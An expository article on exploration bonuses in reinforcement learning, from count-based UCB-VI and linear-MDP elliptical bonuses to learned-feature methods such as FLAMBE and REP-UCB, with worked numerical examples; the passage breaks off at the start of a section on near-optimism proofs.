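# Exploration bonuses computed from learned representations in model-based reinforcement learning

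## What is an exploration bonus, and what changes when the features are unknown?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It gets data only about what it tries, so an agent that always repeats the best action found so far may never discover a better one. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra amount that the agent adds to the reward when it computes what to do next. The bonus is large where the agent has little data and small where it has plenty, and the agent acts as though the reward plus the bonus were the real reward.

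In an environment with a few hundred situations, "little data" means few visits, which the agent can count. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would stay at zero or one. It has to measure its experience using features, a vector of numbers that describes each image more coarsely. Usually nobody can specify the right features in advance, so the agent must learn them as part of a model of the environment, from the same data it gathers while exploring. The theory of bonuses is much simpler when the features are known, and two of its main steps fail when the agent has to learn them.

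### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of S states, a set of A actions, a horizon H, transition probabilities P and a reward function r. Each episode lasts H steps. At step h the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state s′ from the distribution Pₕ(·|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know P. Most of the theory assumes for convenience that it knows r, and this assumption changes little.

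A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from step h to the end of the episode if it starts in s and follows π. The action value Qₕ^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Qₕ^π(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)], with s′ drawn from Pₕ(·|s, a).

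An agent that knew P could find the best policy by working backward. No rewards follow step H, so the action values at step H equal the immediate rewards. The value of the best action in each state at step H determines the action values at step H − 1, and so on back to the first step. This procedure, called value iteration, is one way of planning, which means computing a good policy from a model without further interaction with the environment. The optimal state values are written V* and the optimal action values Q*.

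Many papers drop the fixed horizon and use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 instead, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value:

V^π(s) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …].

The number 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, then takes the place of H. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps.

There are two common ways to score a learner. Regret adds up everything the agent lost, against the best policy, over the K episodes it actually played, where πₖ is its policy in episode k and s₁ᵏ the state in which that episode began:

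Regret(K) = ∑ₖ [V₁*(s₁ᵏ) − V₁^πₖ(s₁ᵏ)].

(Deployment regret, which appears in some of the work on learned features, leaves out the extra episodes that the agent uses to gather data.) A sample-complexity guarantee, also called a PAC guarantee for "probably approximately correct", ignores losses along the way. It bounds the data the agent needs before it can output one policy π̂ with

V₁*(ρ) − V₁^π̂(ρ) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

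where ρ is the distribution of starting states. Low regret implies a guarantee of this kind. If the agent picks one of its K policies uniformly at random, the expected loss of that policy is the expected regret divided by K, and Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ at the price of a factor 1/δ. So regret that grows like √K yields an ε-optimal policy after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε².

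### Counting visits

Suppose the agent has tried the pair (s, a) at step h in N earlier episodes. Its natural estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities is the fraction of those visits that led to each next state. How wrong can it be? Values lie between 0 and H, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of N samples strays from its mean, the estimate of the next step's value is off by roughly H/√N at most. The algorithm UCB-VI, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a bonus b of that same size:

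Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{rₕ(s, a) + Ê[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] + b, H}, with b ≈ H/√N.

Here Ê is the expectation under P̂, and V̂ₕ₊₁ is the largest Q̂ₕ₊₁ in the next state. With H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a state-action pair with 4 visits gets a bonus of 5 and one with 400 visits gets 0.5. Before each episode, the agent repeats the backward calculation with its latest counts. During the episode, it takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state.

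This approach is based on optimism in the face of uncertainty, which Chen and colleagues trace to Lai and Robbins's 1985 work on bandits (MDPs with a single state). Because the bonus covers the estimation error, Q̂ is, with high probability, at least as large as Q* at every state-action pair. The loss in episode k is therefore no larger than V̂₁ − V₁^πₖ. Both terms are values of the same policy, the first in the estimated model with bonuses and the second in the real environment, so they can differ only through bonuses and model errors along the agent's path. If the bonuses on that path are small, the policy is nearly optimal. If they are large, the agent has just visited pairs it knew little about, and their bonuses will be smaller next time.

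The last step is to add up the bonuses. Successive visits to one state-action pair at one step add 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to the sum of 1/N, so this sum grows only logarithmically with the number of visits. Over all pairs and steps, it is at most 2SAH log₂K. The bonuses involve 1/√N, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds their total by order H²√(SAK), up to logarithms. A bonus that uses the estimated variance of the next value (a Bernstein-type bonus) reduces this total by a factor of √H. Chen and colleagues show that UCB-VI with this bonus has regret of order √(SAH³K) once K is large, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

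That lower bound grows with the number of states S, which is enormous for the robot with the camera because its states are images. A better counting method cannot avoid this. The robot can explore efficiently only if the environment has some structure that lets experience in one state carry over to another.

### Linear MDPs and the elliptical bonus

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, work with one such structure, the linear MDP. A feature map φ turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, of length at most 1, and both transitions and rewards are linear in it:

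Pₕ(s′|s, a) = μₕ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a) and rₕ(s, a) = θₕᵀφ(s, a).

The agent knows φ but not θₕ or μₕ. Since μₕ assigns d numbers to every possible next state, it may contain infinitely many unknowns.

A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA, where φ(s, a) is a one-hot vector with its 1 in the position for (s, a). If the entries of φ(s, a) are instead non-negative and sum to 1, μₕ can consist of d fixed distributions over next states, and φ(s, a) gives their mixing proportions. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that any system of the form s′ = f(s, a) + Gaussian noise also has linear transitions, even when f is nonlinear, because the Gaussian density factors into a feature of f(s, a) times a feature of s′. However, the exact features have infinitely many coordinates, and writing them down requires knowing f.

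Linear transitions make every policy's action value linear too. Substituting the two formulas into the Bellman equation gives

Qₕ^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ[θₕ + ∑ μₕ(s′)Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The bracket does not depend on (s, a). It is a single vector w of d numbers, whatever the policy and however irregular Vₕ₊₁^π is as a function of the state. To learn an action value at every pair, the agent has to estimate d numbers per step. Jin and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the states are finite in number and each offers two actions with different features, then Bellman updates keep linear functions linear for all policies only when the transitions themselves are linear in φ.

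Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), follows the pattern of UCB-VI with regression in place of counting. Before each episode it works backward from h = H. At each step it forms the covariance matrix of the data collected so far,

Σ = ∑ᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI,

where φᵢ is the feature vector of the pair visited at step h in episode i, I is the identity matrix and λ = 1. It then fits weights ŵ by regularised least squares, with the observed reward plus the estimated value of the observed next state as the target, and sets

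Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{ŵᵀφ(s, a) + α√(φ(s, a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s, a)), H}.

The term with α is called the elliptical bonus because the vectors that receive equal bonuses form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. The square root is the elliptical norm of φ. Jin and colleagues interpret its inverse square, 1/(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. This is literally true in the tabular case, where Σ is diagonal with N + 1 in the position of each pair, and the bonus is α/√(N + 1).

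Outside the tabular case, data about one state-action pair also count as data about every pair with similar features. For example, if d = 2 and the agent has collected 99 samples with features (1, 0) and none in any other direction, Σ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A pair with features (1, 0) then gets a bonus of 0.1α, even if the agent has never visited that pair. A pair with features (0, 1) gets the full α, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) gets about 0.8α.

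### Why the bonus covers the error

The bonus deserves its place only if it is at least as large as the error of the regression. Fix some function V of the next state. By linearity its true expectation is φ(s, a)ᵀw for some vector w, and the regression returns φ(s, a)ᵀŵ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Inserting Σ^(−1/2)Σ^(1/2) between φ and ŵ − w and then applying it gives

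|φ(s, a)ᵀ(ŵ − w)| ≤ √(φ(s, a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s, a)) × √((ŵ − w)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w)).

The left factor is the elliptical norm of the pair (s, a). The right factor does not depend on (s, a). Its square is the sum of the squared errors ŵ makes on the collected data, measured against the true expectations, plus a small term from the regularisation. Standard regression theory bounds this quantity. So one number, α, computed once for the whole data set, gives an error bound at every pair, visited or not.

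An α of order H√d would be enough if V were fixed before the data were collected. But the agent uses V̂ₕ₊₁, which it computed from the same episodes, and the usual proof requires V to be independent of the data. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the bound for all functions that V̂ₕ₊₁ could be. Each of these functions has a bonus that contains a d × d matrix, and covering all such matrices adds another factor of √d, so α is of order dH, up to logarithms.

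Optimism then follows by induction from the last step. At step H the bonus exceeds the error, so Q̂ is at least Q* at every state-action pair. If V̂ₕ₊₁ is at least Vₕ₊₁* in every state, the same reasoning gives the inequality at step h. The induction needs the inequality to hold at every pair because the agent takes a maximum over actions in whatever state comes next, so underestimating the value of a single pair could break the argument at the previous step.

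### The elliptical potential lemma

In the table, the bonuses added up slowly because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly. The elliptical potential lemma is the corresponding fact for feature vectors. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be any sequence of vectors of length at most 1, let Σ₀ = I, and let Σₜ = Σₜ₋₁ + φₜφₜᵀ. Then

∑ₜ φₜᵀΣₜ₋₁⁻¹φₜ ≤ 2 log(det Σₙ / det Σ₀) ≤ 2d log(1 + n).

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) gives a short proof. Adding φₜφₜᵀ to the matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + φₜᵀΣₜ₋₁⁻¹φₜ, so a vector in a poorly sampled direction increases the determinant by a large factor, up to 2 here. After n vectors the determinant cannot exceed (1 + n)ᵈ, so it can double only about d log₂(1 + n) times. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the elliptical norms themselves sum to at most √(2dn log(1 + n)).

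The lemma holds however the vectors are chosen, even if an adversary chooses them. It is a standard tool for linear bandits, and *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) cites Dani and colleagues (2008) and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2011) among the works that use it. Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020) give a new proof in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* and point to a similar argument in a 2002 paper by Auer.

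The regret of LSVI-UCB is now a matter of multiplication. By optimism, the total loss is at most twice the sum of the bonuses the agent met, plus a smaller term for random fluctuation. The bonuses are α, of order dH, times elliptical norms, which sum to order √(dK) at each of the H steps. The product is

Regret(K) of order d^(3/2)H²√K,

up to logarithms, with neither S nor A in it. Jin and colleagues write the same bound as √(d³H³T), where T = KH is the number of steps. Dividing by K gives an ε-optimal policy after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. (Their paper has d³H³/ε², one factor of H fewer than their own regret bound supports.)

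LSVI-UCB's regret rate is no longer the best known. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu et al., 2022) uses a Bernstein-type bonus and achieves the optimal regret for linear MDPs up to logarithmic factors. Its first version contained an error in how it constructed the optimistic value function, which Hu and colleagues fixed with a technique from He and colleagues. LSVI-UCB is still the natural reference point for learned features because the bonuses in later algorithms are modeled on its own.

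### When nobody supplies the features

A low-rank MDP has the same factorisation of the transition probabilities, P(s′|s, a) = μ*(s′)ᵀφ*(s, a), but the agent knows neither factor. It is called low-rank because the matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, has rank at most d. In *FLAMBE*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020) list "factorizing MDP", "factored linear MDP" and "linear MDP" as earlier names for much the same object, and prefer "low rank" when the features are unknown.

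Instead of φ*, the agent receives a class Φ of candidate feature maps, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent, and a similar class for μ*. Realizability is the assumption that these classes contain the true maps. It cannot simply be dropped, because Agarwal and colleagues show that low rank alone does not allow guarantees independent of the number of states. With realizability, the aim is a bound that depends on d and the logarithm of the number of candidates.

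Latent-variable models are the most intuitive example. When the robot moves between rooms, its current image and action determine the probability that it enters each room next, and the room it enters then produces an image at random. The room is the latent variable z, φ*(s, a) lists the room probabilities, μ*(s′) lists how likely each room is to produce the image s′, and d is the number of rooms.

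If, in addition, no image can come from two different rooms, the model is a block MDP. A decoder can then map each image to the room it came from. An agent that knew this decoder could go back to counting visits to each pair of room and action, which amounts to using one-hot features. But the agent has to find the decoder first.

Low-rank MDPs are considerably more general than these two examples. For any d ≥ 2 and any M, Agarwal and colleagues construct an environment with M states and rank d that needs M latent states as a block MDP, one for each state. They also show that some environments of rank about n² need exponentially many latent values in n, even in their smallest latent-variable description. The gap arises because latent-variable descriptions use probabilities, which cannot be negative, whereas the entries of φ* and μ* can be.

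The agent has to learn φ̂ while it explores, rather than learning φ̂ first and then running LSVI-UCB with it, because a good φ̂ requires data from all over the environment and the agent needs features to collect that data. Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, do this with an algorithm called REP-UCB, which refits its model in every round and computes an elliptical bonus from the latest φ̂. They identify two places where the argument for linear MDPs fails when the features are learned.

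When the features are unknown, the agent loses the error bound that held at every state-action pair. If it knows φ*, its estimated model and the true model are both linear in φ*(s, a), so their difference is φ*(s, a) times an error in the weights, and Cauchy–Schwarz can bound the two factors separately. With a learned map φ̂, the difference is μ̂(s′)ᵀφ̂(s, a) − μ*(s′)ᵀφ*(s, a), which has no common factor. Statistical theory still bounds the model's average error over the kind of data the agent has collected, but the error at a rare pair can be large even when the average is small.

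In the two-dimensional example, suppose the agent has its 99 samples with true features (1, 0), and consider an unvisited pair with true features (0, 1). The data doesn't rule out a learned map that assigns (1, 0) to that pair as well. Its bonus would then be 0.1α instead of α, while the model's prediction there could be entirely wrong. The induction that established optimism fails if there is even one such pair. Bounds that hold at every pair do exist for some nonlinear models with a small "eluder dimension" (roughly, the number of data points that can each be unpredictable from the ones before), but the only examples Uehara and colleagues know of are linear models and close relatives of them.

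The elliptical potential lemma also no longer applies. Its proof tracks a single matrix that grows by one term φₜφₜᵀ at a time. When the agent refits φ̂, every old sample gets a new feature vector, so the whole matrix changes and its determinant may fall. As an extreme example with d = 2, suppose each round's refitted map places all earlier samples at (1, 0) and the newest pair at (0, 1). The newest pair then has elliptical norm 1 in every round, and after 10,000 rounds the norms sum to 10,000. For a fixed map, the lemma would cap the sum at about 600. A sensible learner need not behave this badly, but the lemma doesn't exclude this case, and bonuses that never shrink don't yield a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

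## How is the bonus computed from a learned feature map?

When φ is learned rather than known, an algorithm also needs rules for which version of the feature map to use in the bonus and how to treat samples collected under a different version. REP-UCB takes the simplest approach and uses the newest map for everything, including old samples. An earlier algorithm, FLAMBE, used the elliptical norm to explore without any reward, and REP-UCB is in many ways a simplification of it.

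### FLAMBE: exploring without a reward

Agarwal and colleagues designed FLAMBE ("Feature Learning And Model-Based Exploration") for an agent that explores before it knows its task. The agent's goal is a model that predicts the next state well wherever any policy might lead. Formally, for every policy π and every step h, the average error

E[TV(P̂ₕ(·|s, a), Pₕ(·|s, a))]

should be at most ε, where (s, a) is the pair that π reaches at step h in the real environment. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. With such a model the agent can plan for any reward function without collecting more data. A robot could explore a building once, then deliver parcels in it one day and clean its floors the next.

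FLAMBE keeps a separate data set and learns a separate pair (φ̂ₕ, μ̂ₕ) for each step h of an episode. In each iteration, and for each step h, the agent follows its current exploration policies up to step h, takes a random action there and records the transition. After n such episodes, it fits φ̂ₕ and μ̂ₕ to all the transitions it has recorded at that step. It then uses the learned model to compute better exploration policies for the next iteration. The agent has to simulate all the earlier steps to find policies that explore a late step, so exploration progresses from the early steps to the later ones.

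A subroutine called the elliptical planner computes these policies entirely inside the learned model. It starts from Σ = I and searches for the policy with the largest expected value of φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂, the squared elliptical norm, at the chosen step. It adds that policy's expected φ̂φ̂ᵀ to Σ and searches again. When no policy's expected value exceeds a threshold β, the planner stops and returns all the policies it found, and the agent picks one at random for each episode.

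For example, suppose that d = 2, one policy always reaches the features (1, 0), and another always reaches (0, 1). After the planner has chosen each policy k times, both feature vectors have a squared norm of 1/(k + 1). With β = 0.1, the planner stops at k = 9 and returns eighteen policies, nine of each kind. The search always ends because φ̂ stays fixed during a call to the planner, which allows the elliptical potential lemma to apply. Each added policy contributes more than β to a sum that grows only logarithmically, so the planner can add at most about d/β policies, up to logarithmic factors.

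At every call, the elliptical planner resets its matrix to I and builds it up from the features that the model predicts for the policies chosen so far. Real data affect the matrix only through φ̂ and μ̂. The squared norm therefore measures how much a new policy would add to those already chosen, and does not directly measure how often the agent has visited a state.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the learned features φ̂ can differ from the true features φ* even when the model containing them is accurate. A policy that covers every direction of φ̂ may therefore miss a direction of φ*. Their proof handles this by having the agent take a random action after running such a policy.

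Uehara and colleagues object that FLAMBE separates exploration from the pursuit of reward and can't share data between time steps. The separation makes sense when the reward is unknown, but it makes an agent that knows the reward waste effort learning to predict parts of the environment that no good policy would visit.

### One round of REP-UCB

REP-UCB explores and pursues reward in a single loop. Uehara and colleagues present it for discounted problems in which the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so one map φ̂ works for the whole episode and every sample helps to fit it. The agent knows the reward r, scaled so that the total discounted reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. It starts with a policy π₀ that acts at random, and in each round n it updates πₙ₋₁ to πₙ.

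The agent begins the round by collecting data. It rolls in with πₙ₋₁ and stops with probability 1 − γ before each action, so with γ = 0.99 it takes 99 actions on average before stopping in some state s. It then takes a uniformly random action a, observes the next state s′, takes another random action a′, and observes s″. It adds (s, a, s′) to a data set D and (s′, a′, s″) to a second data set D′, and discards the roll-in transitions. An episode of about a hundred steps therefore yields two samples. The actions are random because the proof requires data about every action, including those that πₙ₋₁ would never take.

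Next, the agent refits its model by maximum likelihood. Among all candidate pairs (μ, φ) it chooses the one that maximises

∑ ln μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all the samples in D and D′. Each candidate pair is a complete model of the environment, and μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a) is the probability it gives to the transition that actually happened. Small differences in these probabilities add up quickly. If one candidate typically gives the observed next state a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.4, then after 100 samples the data are about five billion times as likely under the first candidate. (Other ways of fitting the features exist, but not all of them preserve the guarantee.)

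With high probability, the model the agent chooses has an average squared error of at most about L/n over the distribution of the data, where L = ln(|M|n/δ) and |M| is the number of candidate models. The error f(s, a) is the sum over next states of the absolute differences between the learned and the true probabilities, which can never exceed 2. The bound holds because if a candidate's squared errors f² over the data add up to much more than L, then with high probability the true model has a higher likelihood, so the agent won't choose that candidate.

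The agent now rebuilds its covariance matrix with the new map:

Σ̂ₙ = ∑ φ̂ₙ(s, a)φ̂ₙ(s, a)ᵀ + λₙI,

summing over the pairs (s, a) in D alone. To do this, it has to store every pair it has sampled and compute the features of all of them again in each round.

The bonus is

b̂ₙ(s, a) = min(αₙ√(φ̂ₙ(s, a)ᵀΣ̂ₙ⁻¹φ̂ₙ(s, a)), 2).

Apart from the cap, this is the LSVI-UCB bonus with φ̂ₙ in place of φ. The cap is 2 because the model error f never exceeds 2. Since true values lie between 0 and 1, f also bounds how much the error can change the predicted value of the next state, so a larger bonus is unnecessary.

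Finally, the agent plans. It computes the policy πₙ that is best in the learned model when the reward is r + b̂ₙ. The learned model is a linear MDP whose feature map the agent knows, because it has just chosen it. Action values in this model have the form

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + b̂ₙ(s, a) + γφ̂ₙ(s, a)ᵀw,

so the agent can find them with least-squares value iteration, as in LSVI-UCB. In the next round, the agent rolls in with πₙ. After N rounds, its output is a uniform mixture of π₁, …, π_N, which means that it draws one of them at random and follows it for a whole episode.

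Planning lets a bonus influence the agent's actions many steps before the agent reaches it. Suppose the robot with the camera has hardly any data about a room ten steps away, and its model predicts that it can certainly get there. A bonus of 2 in that room adds 2 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.8, to the value of setting out for it, which is more than the total real reward possible in an episode. But the agent uses the same learned model to plan the route, so if the model wrongly predicts that no route exists, the bonus has no effect on the plan.

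Some recent algorithms keep most of this loop. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to problems in which the agent must also keep a second quantity, such as a measure of safety, above a threshold. Its algorithm fits the features by maximum likelihood and adds a bonus to both the reward and the second quantity. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, but its algorithm learns φ̂ and not μ̂. Without μ̂ there is no model to plan in, so the algorithm runs an LSVI-UCB regression on the learned features instead.

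### How a refit changes the bonus

Refitting can change the bonus of a state-action pair even if the agent has collected no new data about that pair or similar ones. The following example uses only the elliptical norm, without α or the cap. Suppose that d = 2, λ = 1, and the current map places all eight of the agent's samples at (1, 0). Then Σ̂ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. A pair with features (1, 0) has norm 1/√9 = 1/3, one with features (0, 1) has norm 1, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) has norm √(0.36/9 + 0.64) ≈ 0.82.

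When the agent refits its model, the new map places four of the eight samples at (0, 1). In the robot's case, the old map might have given two similar doorways the same features, while the new map gives them different ones. Both diagonal entries of Σ̂ become 5, and every vector of length 1 has a Σ̂⁻¹ norm of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

| Features of the pair | Norm with all eight samples at (1, 0) | Norm after four move to (0, 1) |
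|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.45 |

With a fixed map, new data can only lower a norm. Here the norm at (1, 0) has risen by a third, because only half of the samples previously mapped to this direction still map to it. The norm at (0, 1) has more than halved. If the new map is right, both changes are improvements, since the agent already had data about the second doorway that the old map attributed to the first. If the new map is wrong, the agent now has much less incentive to explore a direction it has never sampled.

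A refit can also change the features of the pair being scored. Suppose it leaves all eight samples at (1, 0) but moves an unvisited pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1). That pair's norm triples from 1/3 to 1, although Σ̂ hasn't changed.

It might seem safer to keep the old matrix and use the new map only for new samples. That would fail for a simple reason. The data never determine the coordinates of φ̂, because the agent can swap the two coordinates of φ̂, and those of μ̂ with them, without changing any predicted probability. The swapped pair has exactly the same likelihood, so a refit may return it by chance. With the old matrix, the agent would then give the norm of 1/3 to the direction it has never sampled and the norm of 1 to the one it has sampled eight times. Rebuilding the matrix from the stored pairs swaps its diagonal entries as well, and every pair keeps its bonus. The same holds for any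 rotation R of the features, since

(Rφ)ᵀ(RΣRᵀ)⁻¹(Rφ) = φᵀΣ⁻¹φ,

and rotating the features turns Σ into RΣRᵀ, including its λI term.

Rescaling, however, can change the norm. The agent can halve the second coordinate of φ̂ and double that of μ̂, again without changing any prediction, as long as both stay within the length limits in the definition of a low-rank MDP. A pair at (0, 1) then moves to (0, 0.5), and if there are no data in that direction, its norm drops from 1 to 0.5. After N samples in that direction, the norm is 1/√(N + 4) instead of 1/√(N + 1). Halving a coordinate therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the regularisation in that direction, which matters only when data are scarce.

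### What α and λ pay for

Uehara and colleagues set the two parameters, up to constants, to

αₙ = √((A + d²)γL) and λₙ = dL,

where A is the number of actions and L is again ln(|M|n/δ). The logarithm has the same job as the one in the bonus for counted visits, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives as 2H√(ln(SAHK/δ)/N). In both cases, the more estimates there are that could go wrong by chance, the larger the bonus has to be. For counts these are the estimates for each state, action, step and episode, and for learned features they are the candidate models.

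The formula for α comes from the proof that the agent's estimates are nearly optimistic. The proof needs the bonuses to cover the model's error on average over the path of a policy, and it arrives at

α² ≈ γ(AL + λd + L).

The term AL accounts for the model's statistical error. Over n samples, the fitted model's squared errors add up to about L. The agent collected those samples by taking random actions, but a policy may always choose one particular action. A random action matches the policy's choice with probability only 1/A, so the error on the policy's actions can be up to A times the average.

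The λd term comes from the regulariser λI. As in the linear case, the error bound multiplies the elliptical norm by the size of a weight vector w, measured through wᵀΣw. Since Σ contains λI, wᵀΣw includes λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² can be as large as d. In LSVI-UCB this contribution is minor because λ = 1. Here λ = dL, so the term becomes d²L, which gives the d² in the formula for α.

The remaining L comes from a step in the proof that replaces the model's predictions on the sampled pairs with the true transition probabilities. It is no larger than AL, so the published formula absorbs it into the constants.

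λ has to be much larger than 1 so that Σ̂ gives similar norms to the matrix that the agent would get on average if it collected its data many times over. The agent picks φ̂ using the same samples, so this has to hold for every map in the class Φ at once, which is harder than for a single fixed map. Suppose that under some candidate map the data should contain m samples in a certain direction on average. The chance that they contain none is about e⁻ᵐ, so with |Φ| candidates, there could well be one with m close to ln|Φ| and no samples in that direction. If λ were tiny, the elliptical norm in that direction would be far larger under Σ̂ than under the average matrix. With λ = m, the two norms are 1/√m and 1/√(2m), which differ only by a factor of √2. λ has an extra factor of d because the comparison must hold in all directions of a d-dimensional space.

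### The parameters in numbers

To see what these settings mean in practice, take A = 4 actions and d = 10 features, fix L at 20, and set γ and all the unspecified constants to 1. An L of 20 corresponds, for example, to 10,000 candidate models, δ = 0.05 and about 2,400 rounds. Then

α = √((4 + 100) × 20) ≈ 46 and λ = 10 × 20 = 200.

In α², the model's statistical error contributes 80 and the regulariser λ contributes 2,000, so nearly all of the bonus compensates for the regularisation.

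Suppose N of the agent's samples have features of length 1 in some direction and the rest have features orthogonal to it. Another pair with features of length 1 in that direction then gets a bonus of α/√(λ + N), capped at 2. With no samples in the direction, the formula gives 3.2, so the bonus is 2. The bonus falls below 2 when λ + N exceeds α²/4 = 520, which takes about 320 samples. D receives one sample per round, so getting the bonus below 2 in all ten directions takes at least 3,200 rounds. The bonus falls to 1 after 1,880 samples in a direction and to 0.1 after about 208,000.

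Until some direction has 320 samples, the bonus doesn't distinguish between directions. If every learned feature vector has length 1, each pair gets a bonus of 2, whether the agent has 300 samples like it or none. A constant bonus adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the agent plans as though there were no bonus. In this phase it discovers new things only through the two random actions at the end of each roll-in, whatever the roll-in policy happens to reach, and changes in the fitted model.

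The number of samples at which the bonus falls below its cap is L × ((A + d²)/4 − d), so it grows in proportion to L and roughly with the square of d. Raising d from 10 to 20 raises it to 1,620. For neural networks, L is the greater problem. A small network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^320,000 possible settings. The logarithm of that number is about 222,000, which would put the threshold at roughly 3.5 million samples per direction. Counting settings is a crude measure of a class of functions because many settings give nearly the same function, and finer measures lead to smaller values. These are values for which a proof works, not recommended settings for a real agent.

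Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, remove the largest term in α. Their algorithm, Opt-AC, has a fixed horizon H and improves its policy step by step with a method that is cheaper than full planning. Otherwise it computes the bonus much as REP-UCB does, with a maximum-likelihood fit and a covariance matrix that it rebuilds from all past data with the newest map. The parameters, again up to constants, are

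λ = 1/d and α² = λd + AL.

Now λd is 1 for any number of features. Huang and colleagues can use such a small λ because their proof uses the matrix of sampled features directly, without comparing it with an average matrix. They cap the product of α and the elliptical norm at 1 and then multiply it by 3H, because in their setting each step's reward can be as large as 1 and an error in one prediction can affect the value of all later steps.

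With A = 4, d = 10 and L = 20, α is 9 for Opt-AC and 46 for REP-UCB, and the bonus leaves its cap after about 81 samples in a direction for Opt-AC and 320 for REP-UCB. Neither paper specifies its constants, so the gap at a single value of d doesn't mean much, but the growth with d is more informative. At d = 100, REP-UCB's α rises to about 447 and its bonus leaves the cap only after about 48,000 samples in a direction, while Opt-AC's figures stay at 9 and 81.

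## Why is the estimate optimistic if the bonus does not bound the model's error?

LSVI-UCB is optimistic because its bonus at each state-action pair bounds the estimation error there. That guarantee is lost when φ̂ replaces φ*, and Uehara and colleagues stress that REP-UCB's bonus is not designed to bound the model's error at each pair. A pair can have a bonus near zero and a model error f of 2, the largest possible.

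The agent's estimates are still nearly optimistic because the bonus at one state-action pair covers the model's error one step later.

### The near-optimism lemma

Fix a round n. Let V^π be the true value of a policy π, and let V̂^π be its value in the learned model when the reward is r + b̂ₙ, both averaged over starting states. Uehara and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every round and every policy satisfy

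V̂^π ≥ V^π − c√(AL/((1 − γ)n)),

where c is a constant and L = ln(|M|n/δ), as before. The square-root term is the shortfall, the most by which the agent can underestimate a policy.

This is a much weaker property than having Q̂ ≥ Q* at every pair, but it is enough. Let π* be the best policy in the real environment. The agent chose πₙ because no policy has a higher estimated value, so V̂^πₙ ≥ V̂^π* and

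V^π* − V^πₙ ≤ V̂^π* − V^πₙ + shortfall ≤ V̂^πₙ − V^πₙ + shortfall.

The loss of πₙ is therefore at most the amount by which the agent overestimates its value, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. This inequality uses only the fact that πₙ has the highest estimated value, although the agent finds πₙ by maximizing over actions in every state of the learned model.

### The simulation lemma

To prove near-optimism, one has to compare the values of the same policy in two models. The simulation lemma does this exactly. Imagine that the robot follows π inside the learned model for t steps, collecting bonuses, and then finishes the episode in the real environment without them. With t = 0 the expected total is V^π, and as t grows it approaches V̂^π. Going from t to t + 1 changes two things: the robot collects one more bonus, and it draws one more next state from P̂ instead of P. Adding up these changes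 over all t gives

V̂^π − V^π = 1/(1 − γ) × E[b̂(s, a) + γ(E_P̂[V^π(s′)] − E_P[V^π(s′)])].

The outer expectation is over the pair (s, a) at which a roll-in with π in the learned model stops, given a probability 1 − γ of stopping before each action. Averaging over this stopping point and dividing by 1 − γ gives a discounted sum over the episode. The lemma is purely algebraic, and *Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning in Low-Rank POMDP* (2023), which treats partially observed environments, applies it to a learned model whose entries need not be proper probabilities.

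Replacing P by P̂ changes the expected next value by at most f(s, a). Hence

V̂^π − V^π ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × E[b̂(s, a) − f(s, a)].

We still have to show that the average bonus is at least as large as the average model error over the pairs that π visits in the learned model, even though f may be far larger than b̂ at some of those pairs.

### Looking one step back

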